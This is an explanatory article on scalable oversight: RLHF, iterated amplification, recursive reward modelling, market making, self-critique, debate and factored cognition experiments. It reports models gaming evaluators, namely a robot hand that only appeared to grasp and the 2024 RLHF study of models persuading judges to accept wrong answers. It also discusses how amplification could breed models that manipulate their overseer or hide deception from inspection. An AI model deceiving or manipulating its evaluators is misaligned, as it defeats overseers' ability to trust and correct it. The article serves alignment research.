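# Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, self-critique and market making as methods of scalable oversight

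## Why human judgement runs out on hard tasks

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems reliable feedback on tasks that their human overseers cannot judge unaided. It arises because developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. People choose the better of two outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the ones they prefer. A reader can tell fairly easily whether a summary of a news story leaves out the main point. It is harder to tell whether ten thousand lines of code contain a security hole, and harder still to tell whether a transit plan will serve a city well in thirty years. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed several ways to extend human judgement to such tasks, mostly by having AI systems help with the judging. Four of them are iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making and self-critique.

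### Training from human feedback

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score for each attempt at a task and changes to score higher. A program can keep score in a computer game, but nobody knows how to write a program that scores most useful work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind learned the score from people instead, using Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks, and reinforcement learning trained the system to raise the reward model's score. These steps ran at the same time, so new comparisons kept correcting the reward model as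 the behaviour changed.

The reward model turns choices into numbers with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If it gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two about 88%. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games in a similar way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The 2017 version also allowed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

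Because the reward model gives feedback in the person's place, training needs little human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a score for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on that score did a clumsier flip.

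*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3, a model that continues text. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning against that reward model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

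### When a convincing answer beats a good one

In a 2017 experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be holding it. The reward model had correctly learned that the evaluator preferred clips that looked like grasping, and a hand in the right place looked like grasping. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. They could do so because they knew what a real grasp looks like and had spotted the trick. When the task is to judge a long scientific argument, there may be nobody who knows what a correct answer looks like and spots the equivalent trick.

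Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models, using paid human evaluators. They used two models of about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. One answered two-choice questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check whether the evaluators' judgements were correct.

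For the reading questions, the study used two reward models, one trained on earlier human verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. In the programming task, a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. On 250 questions per task, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both were paid more for correct verdicts.

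| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

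Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first row, the evaluators ended up performing worse than chance. They had not become lazy, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the reading model made up statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and it gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

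The study became a standard citation for the danger, but later work found flaws in its training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the study's code cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. About a third of the programming problems had lost text too. Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, restoring the full stories and switching to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer climbed at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They also accept the general worry, and say that optimising for ordinary users'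 feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. That is a fair description of a weak judge, but scalable oversight is about cases where the model can find the right answer and the judge cannot check it. Here the reading model usually had no way to be right, so it could only learn to persuade. The human results do show that people accept more wrong answers from a model whose reward does not depend on correctness, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

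*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. The same training also made four kinds of misleading language more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Work that a machine can check

Some very hard tasks avoid this problem because a computer can judge the result. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. At 17 million lines, the proof was too long for anyone to referee by reading, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release,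 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Developers use the same property in training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes current practice as keeping RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, and adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for domains where answers can be checked. But the check has to be complete. The programming model in the 2024 study also trained on an automatic reward, and two easy tests were not enough to make its programs correct.

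Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written in the formal language. People still have to judge whether that statement captures the question they had in mind and whether the answer is worth having.

In fields less like mathematics, there is often nothing to check an answer against. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do the whole task or take in enough of it to grade someone else's work. A system could in principle be trained on actual results, but it would learn very slowly from one economic outcome every few years. Developers may be tempted to reward something they can measure quickly instead, such as user satisfaction, but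 a system can raise that measure by manipulating users.

### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Most of the proposals for work of this kind rely on the assumption, stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), that for many of the tasks people want done, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Evaluation can be easier because it takes less labour or fewer insights. In the backflip experiment, for example, nobody on the project could have steered the robot's joints through the jump, but evaluators typically compared two clips in three to five seconds.

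Leike and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating an answer is no easier than producing one when the set of possible answers is tiny, as with yes-or-no questions. A person who cannot work out whether a bridge design is safe cannot grade the answer "yes" either. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

Asking a model to explain its answer helps only if bad explanations tend to look bad. In the 2024 reading task, every answer came with an argument, and these arguments persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. The judges would have caught more errors with an afternoon instead of three minutes. Still, when judges ask for an explanation, they have to evaluate that explanation, and the model has more room to persuade them.

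Evaluating a task can also be easier than doing it but too hard for a person. Reviewing a proposed change to a power grid, for example, might take a tenth of the effort of designing it and still be more than any reviewer can manage. Leike and colleagues list several things that an unaided evaluator cannot assess, including machine code, folded proteins, and actions with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. The evaluator therefore needs help, and must be able to assess that help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this second assumption explicitly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*: judging the assistance must be easier than judging the base task, meaning the work being evaluated. Their example is a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out than to find.

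OpenAI based a research strategy on these ideas. It wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that it did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for AI with general human-level ability, because models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. It planned to train models that help people evaluate, and eventually to have AI do most of the research on making AI safe, because it believed that reviewing such research is "substantially easier than producing it". If that belief is wrong, reviewers could approve research that only looks sound, as the person watching the robot hand approved a grasp that only looked real.

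### The proposals

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in October 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

In November 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses ordinary human feedback to train assistants for narrow jobs such as summarising or checking. These assistants help people judge the work of a more capable model, which can later help them judge the next one.

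Evan Hubinger described market making in a 2020 forum post, *AI safety via market making*. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will end up believing about a question. Another, the trader, is rewarded for arguments that change the prediction. Training aims for a prediction that no further argument can change, and that prediction serves as the answer.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the self-critique method in June 2022. They trained the same language model to do a task and to write critiques that point out flaws in an answer. A human evaluator reads the critiques next to the answer and decides whether the flaws are real.

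Debate is the rival method that researchers have tested most, and it is older than all four. Irving, Christiano and Amodei published it in May 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and needs to follow only the line of argument that the debaters chose to dispute. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

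In consultancy, a single model or human expert argues for one answer with no opposing debater, and a judge decides whether to accept it. Julian Michael and colleagues used consultancy as the baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. A judge who trusted every consultant would therefore be right on half the questions, no better than guessing between two answers.

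## Iterated amplification: learning from a person helped by copies of the model

Iterated amplification alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person answers questions with help from copies of the current model. In the distillation step, the model learns to give those answers by itself.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. To answer a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer, A. For example, if H has to compare two plans for a city's public transport, H might ask which would be more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and then weigh up the replies.

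H does not need to see all the material. If the question is about the risks in a hundred-page design document, H can split it into questions about smaller and smaller parts, until each question depends on a few isolated facts.

A person cannot do this millions of times, so a second model, H', learns to do H's part. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
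2. H' trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, so that it learns to go straight from the question to the answer.

H' should need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task, because it learns only how to split questions and combine replies. But H' has to keep learning throughout training, since X's replies change as X improves and H' must predict how H would respond to the new ones.

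Questions are split only one level at a time, so X answers each subquestion directly. X's training pairs leave out the subquestions, so X can learn any shortcut that leads to the same answers. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

### A moving target and no outside reward

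At first X answers at random and is no help to H, but H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for simple pieces of slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The system X imitates includes X itself, so it improves whenever X does. Progress continues as long as H with several copies of X does better than one copy alone, even if only 10% better.

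Programs that play board games already learned in a similar way. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on the game of Hex. A neural network suggests moves quickly, and a slower search program tries out thousands of continuations to find better ones. The network learns to imitate the search, then steers the next search towards promising moves. In one test, a search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Doubling the number of continuations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

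AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same loop for chess, shogi and Go. For each position its network gives a probability p(a) for every move a, and a prediction v of the game's result. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, training reduces this quantity:

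(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the search assigns to move a, and z is the actual result under the rules of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The sum over moves trains the network to match the search's move probabilities, and the squared term trains it to predict the actual result. Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the sum but none to the squared term. X learns to match Amplify^H(X), with no final score to show whether both are wrong.

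The goal comes from H instead. When combining the replies about the two transport plans, H makes a value judgement about how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth. X is supposed to learn such judgements as it becomes more capable. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

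Without a score, the process is less likely to be stable. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) compares the method with AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. In the comments, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even when both sides play badly, so the program always gets some information from outside. Paul Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

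### A worked example: 13 moves by halving

One task in those experiments was to apply a permutation many times. A permutation is a rule that moves the object in each position to a new position, and never moves two objects to the same one. Suppose there are eight positions, and the rule moves objects around this loop:

1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 7 → 3 → 8 → 5 → 1

The question is where an object that starts in position 1 will be after 13 moves. H can look up any single move but does not see the whole loop. H's method is to halve the number of moves: 13 moves are 6 moves, then 6 more, then 1. If σ stands for one move, the general rules for even and odd numbers are

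σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

| Question | H's subquestions, with the correct replies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 moves from position 1 | 6 moves from 1? (8) 6 moves from 8? (7) 1 move from 7? (3) | 3 |
| 6 moves from position 1 | 3 moves from 1? (2) 3 moves from 2? (8) | 8 |
| 3 moves from position 1 | 1 move from 1? (4) 1 move from 4? (6) 1 move from 6? (2) | 2 |

X learns from the bottom of the table up. Questions about 2 or 3 moves need only single-move lookups, which are always correct, so H can answer them correctly while X is still guessing, and X learns them first. X can then help H with questions about 4 to 7 moves, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63. Questions about 13 moves come up from the start of training, but the early answers are useless because they depend on X's guesses about 6 moves.

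Halving a question saves H work only because X has already learned the answers to the halves. Once X has learned the 6-move questions, H needs only the top row to answer the 13-move question. Without a trained X, H would have to follow the rule all the way down, which takes 13 single-move lookups, as many as making the moves one by one.

### What the 2018 experiment found

Christiano and colleagues tested five tasks of this kind, with a short program in the role of H. The problem size (the number of positions in the permutation, for example) grew from 8 to 64, increasing each time X matched at least 85% of its target answers.

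| Task | How H splits the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a permutation | Halve the number of moves | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined from other variables | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
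| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step of the route, ask for the distance from there, then add one | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0 | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

In the distance task, H does not know the first step of the route either. H asks X for a candidate, gets a second one by asking X again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and discards any candidate that is not a neighbour. If both are neighbours, H asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. H can therefore improve on X's answer without knowing the right one.

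For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers with ordinary supervised learning. X learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers to the full questions, and needed at most modestly more training steps. Each question took about twice as much computation, because X and H' each had to run between 3 and 10 times to produce one target answer.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. X still trained on an enormous number of questions, but H' and X produced the answers, so the method needed less outside expertise. The queries were unusually easy to learn from because each task had one simple rule for splitting questions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries.

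Some accuracy was lost at each level. X was always slightly less accurate than Amplify^H'(X), the system it was imitating. That system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level shallower, because it needed several correct replies in a row from X. If X got 99% of 6-move questions right and its errors were independent, both of the replies needed for a 13-move question would be right about 98% of the time. The losses stayed small over the five levels of the permutation task, but a question about a transport system could need many more levels.

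The paper lists four simplifications:

- A program replaced the person, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can split real tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they would do it.
- The tasks had answers that a computer could check, while the method is meant for tasks that have none.
- X learned by imitating answers. For many important uses, the researchers expect to train a reward model on the judgements of Amplify^H(X) instead, and then train X to score well on it.
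- The training questions already covered every subquestion that H would ask. In a realistic project, the designers would have to make sure of that.

### HCH, the ideal limit

Suppose X imitated Amplify^H(X) perfectly. X would then answer any question as H would with access to X. The replies H got from X would also be what H would say with access to X, and so on down. The result is an enormous tree of copies of H, each answering one question and consulting the copies below. Christiano named this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that reaching HCH would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is useful in theory because, if it would give good answers, then training at least has the right target.

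The tree needs some rule to stop the copies of H from passing a question around in circles. No copy needs to understand the whole problem, or even know what it is. Dividing the work this way might let HCH handle tasks beyond human scale, but the copies could also do harm without knowing it. People who each carry out one step of a computer program can likewise run a harmful program without knowing what it does, even if they all mean well. H could refuse to follow instructions that H does not understand, but HCH might then be unable to solve some hard problems.

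Hubinger is fairly hopeful about HCH, because it consists entirely of people and the designers choose who they are and what instructions they follow. He is less sure whether the tree would be capable enough, because some problems may need a flash of insight that no amount of splitting the problem into parts can reproduce.

### Imitation or approval

There are two main ways to train the model on the assisted person's work. In imitative amplification, which the 2018 experiment used, the assisted person answers the question and the model learns to give the same answer. In approval-based amplification, the model answers first, the assisted person rates the answer, and the model learns to get high ratings. Hubinger compares the variants on four criteria, which he applies to every proposal in his overview:

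- Outer alignment: if the model really did pursue the training objective, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: how can the training ensure that the model pursues that objective and not some other one?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this training without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for?

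The last two are included because a safe method does little to reduce the danger from other AI if nobody can afford it or if it produces a weak system.

Imitation has the advantage on outer alignment because its limit is HCH. The limit of approval-based training is a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win the approval of a person whose own advisers are trained the same way. A model can win approval by giving good advice or advice that only sounds good. Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree. The limit of approval-based training can also be HCH if the person decides on an answer before seeing the model's and then rates only how close the two are.

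Approval could produce a more capable system, though. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they come up with them, a model trained on approval can offer ideas that no copy of H would have had, while an imitator is limited to what H would say. Hubinger worries about bad ideas that sound convincing. People will notice if these fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, approval-based training may look better than imitation for a long time without being better.

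The model may also learn more per example from ratings than from a simple measure of how far its answer is from the person's, although a strong language model could make that measure quite informative. Hubinger expects training by imitation to be competitive on tasks that are mostly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not on tasks like fine motor control.

### Do small errors grow?

Every round trains a new model on work that the previous model helped with, so a small departure from what H wants could carry over and grow. The forum post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that this is likely, comparing the process to a random walk in which each step passes an imperfect local test but nothing steers the whole sequence towards a good outcome. A model that behaves well on its present tasks may not behave well on later ones, which are bigger and give it more options.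 For example, a spam filter is harmless partly because it can only filter spam.

The post also describes how H's habits could make things worse. Suppose H runs several copies of the model with different starting points and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans H likes quickly, and after a few rounds the models may be very good at manipulating H. Looking for manipulative copies and discarding them could have the same effect, by favouring the copies that hide their manipulation best. H would have trouble noticing, because H relies on the copies to summarise information and predict consequences.

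This also affects imitative amplification, where H never rates the model's final answer but still chooses among the copies' suggestions. The next model then imitates those choices. This was harmless in the distance task because H could check whether each candidate was a neighbouring point, but H has no comparable check on a thirty-year forecast for a transport plan.

The main reply is that the model does not have to learn H's values exactly. A commenter on the post explains that Christiano wants each model to be corrigible, meaning that it tries to help the user and to keep the user in control. A model with slightly wrong values might have a reason to prevent people from correcting them, whereas one that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful would still let people fix the mistake. Errors might therefore shrink from round to round. The commenter adds that this tolerance of errors may not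 be real, and that it requires H to behave corrigibly. Christiano similarly says that if the first model is close enough to wanting the right things, more time to think may make it smarter and better aligned.

Supporters describe corrigibility as a "basin of attraction" because they expect a system that starts near it to move closer. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that corrigibility, as originally conceived, gives engineers the chance to improve an agent's other properties but doesn't pull the agent towards corrigibility itself. The post treats Christiano's version as a somewhat different notion, in which corrigibility follows from building agents that seek a person's approval for each action.

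The 2018 experiment cannot settle this. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale, without separating what it can do from what it is trying to do. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the method.) The five tasks are like Go in this respect. X's errors stayed small, but they were errors of skill, and the tasks could not have revealed a model that was starting to pursue a different goal.

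### Does the model really imitate?

Even if HCH would be perfectly safe, training might produce a model that gives the right answers for some other reason. For example, it might have its own goal and imitate H only while that serves the goal. Training cannot separate such a model from an honest imitator if their answers are the same.

Hubinger discusses two remedies, the simpler of which is regular inspection. Each time the helper copies are updated, the assisted person examines the new model, using tools that show its internal workings and inputs designed to make it misbehave. That person is always at least as capable as the systems the model learned to imitate. But the model may have become more capable than those systems, and even a weaker model might be able to hide a deception. Inspection may also come too late, because a model that has already become deceptive may start to disguise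 its workings.

It may be easier to check for a property that rules out deception, such as myopia. Here, a myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without considering the answer's effects. A model that considered those effects might give H simpler, less useful replies because they would make H's behaviour easier to predict and imitate.

The other remedy is relaxed adversarial training, which builds the inspection into training. The model learns both to imitate the assisted person and to lower that person's estimate of the chance that it will do something catastrophic. This could steer the model away from becoming deceptive. But it could also teach the model to pass the inspection without becoming safer, and it takes much more of the inspectors' time.

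Making distillation safe could make the method too slow to compete. Under Christiano's 2019 post, a commenter, Ofer, called safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. He gave a 5% chance that a laboratory could use the method to build an aligned system with human-level general ability in at most twice the time needed for an unrestricted one, and a 30% chance that it could do so in at most ten times as long. These are one person's guesses, and he assumed that distillation uses only supervised learning plus whatever is needed to make it safe. Another commenter quoted Christiano as saying that the possible safeguards all seemed very difficult, but that he had not yet found a convincing reason to give up on them.

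## Can hard tasks be broken into parts that people can judge?

Iterated amplification helps only with tasks that can be split into easier parts. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking can generally be split this way. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans loosely state it as the claim that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into easier, understandable, self-contained subtasks. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. For example, a helper should be able to do one part of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it is about physics.

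Ought, a research organisation that ran several of the tests below, explains the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Together they add 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, that adds another 2,500 hours. But nobody has more than 15 minutes, so the extra hours help only if the question divides into parts that one copy can understand in that time.

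Amplification could work with less than this, since a person with several copies of the model only has to do better than one copy alone. The answers to the subquestions only have to help somewhat, and the split can be inefficient. Christiano and colleagues expect coordinating the copies to be easier than managing a team of people, because the copies can work one after another and have no career interests or office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these problems.

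In one example, deciding which of two public transport plans would be more useful is broken into smaller questions: which groups of passengers each plan serves badly, how many people will use it and how often it will break down. Forecasting passenger numbers is further divided into measuring current use, correcting errors in those measurements and extending the trend. An analyst could do any of these jobs without seeing the rest of the comparison. The list of questions can be incomplete, as long as it leads to a better judgement than the model would make without breaking the question down.

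But this weak assumption has to hold in every round. After ten rounds, the model has already learned what it can from the earlier splits, and splitting tasks must still improve on its answers. If splitting stops helping at some level of difficulty, the training stops helping there too.

Researchers split tasks either to produce better answers or to let people judge answers that they could not judge whole, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Imitative amplification serves both purposes, because the assisted person's answer becomes the standard for the model. In most experiments on producing better answers, however, no person does any of the steps, and researchers use known right answers to check whether the split worked.

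### People who see only a fragment

An early test measured how well people performed when they solved puzzles in a relay. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen them. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay teams started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, although the time was unevenly spread and only 25 puzzles attracted more than five players.

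The longest chain had 41 players. They made a lot of progress but never found a one-line bug, and that probably kept them from solving the puzzle. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same participant did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was rarely self-contained, because it required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

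Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. The players had little chance to develop good strategies. A relay is also a poor model of amplification, in which a helper gets one small question without having to catch up on everyone else's work.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment on evaluation that was closer to the theory. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

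The judges did not see the review, and each saw only one step of an argument. Some judged whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim, and others judged whether the quotations established a subclaim. At least four people judged every step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
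|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that the result depended on how Ought combined their verdicts, and Ought chose the best rule for each row afterwards. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy in the last row fell to 59%. The more important comparison is with the second row, where a judge saw all the selected evidence at once. The experiment was too small to show whether splitting the argument into steps improved on that.

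Some of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. This seemed to fit the quotations, in which Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". He meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from details scattered through the review but not from any short quotation. Another review conveyed approval over a whole paragraph, although no single sentence in it contained much about the film's quality. Ought suggested using larger trees of claims and letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, but had not yet tried either.

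### Judging a summary without reading the book

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used splitting for both purposes. A simple program cut a novel into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised the summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Splitting was unavoidable for performance because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

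Splitting the task let people judge the model's summaries without reading the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the team trained the model on these examples and comparisons. People judging a higher-level summary read the summaries from the level below. Collecting the same kind of judgement from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

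To test the result, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

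Training on only the opening section of each book worked about as well as training on every level. The method therefore needs less human feedback, but this also means that feedback on the upper levels added little. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual steps did because errors accumulated from one level to the next.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand in a dance. The model had only that passage as input and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A judge one level up would read about the proposal in a summary and have no reason to doubt it. The instructions made this worse, because judges had to rate each summary against its immediate input and not against the book. However, a person who doubts a particular fact can trace it back through the tree of summaries to the original text.

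### Splitting tasks to get better answers

Ought later moved from human helpers to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe a routine in which developers write a simple program that splits the task, compare its results with correct answers, find the step that fails, and fix that step or split it further. The team applied it to questions about scientific papers.

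| Task | Simple program | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The samples were small, with only 20 trials in the second row. In the first row, a plain search for words such as "placebo" reached 94%, so that task hardly needed a language model. Almost all of the gain came from asking about every paragraph separately. The developers also tried to copy their own reasoning by having the program identify each group in the trial and ask whether it received a placebo, but this added little.

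Reppert and colleagues value visible steps for safety because a person can inspect them and find where an answer went wrong. But their developers always had the correct answer to guide them. On a task that needs scalable oversight, developers would have to recognise a bad step without it.

Visible steps are useful only if the answer depends on them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split a question, answer each subquestion in a separate context, and then combine the answers. The written steps reflected how the model reached its answer more faithfully than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but the model lost some accuracy. This is evidence that splitting a question can make reasoning easier to inspect, but it leaves open whether a person inspecting it would catch the errors.

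By late 2025, splitting had made much longer tasks possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

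For every move, the system sampled answers until one was ahead of all others by k votes. Suppose the model gets a move right with probability p, and always makes the same mistake when it gets it wrong. The chance that the vote picks the right move is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

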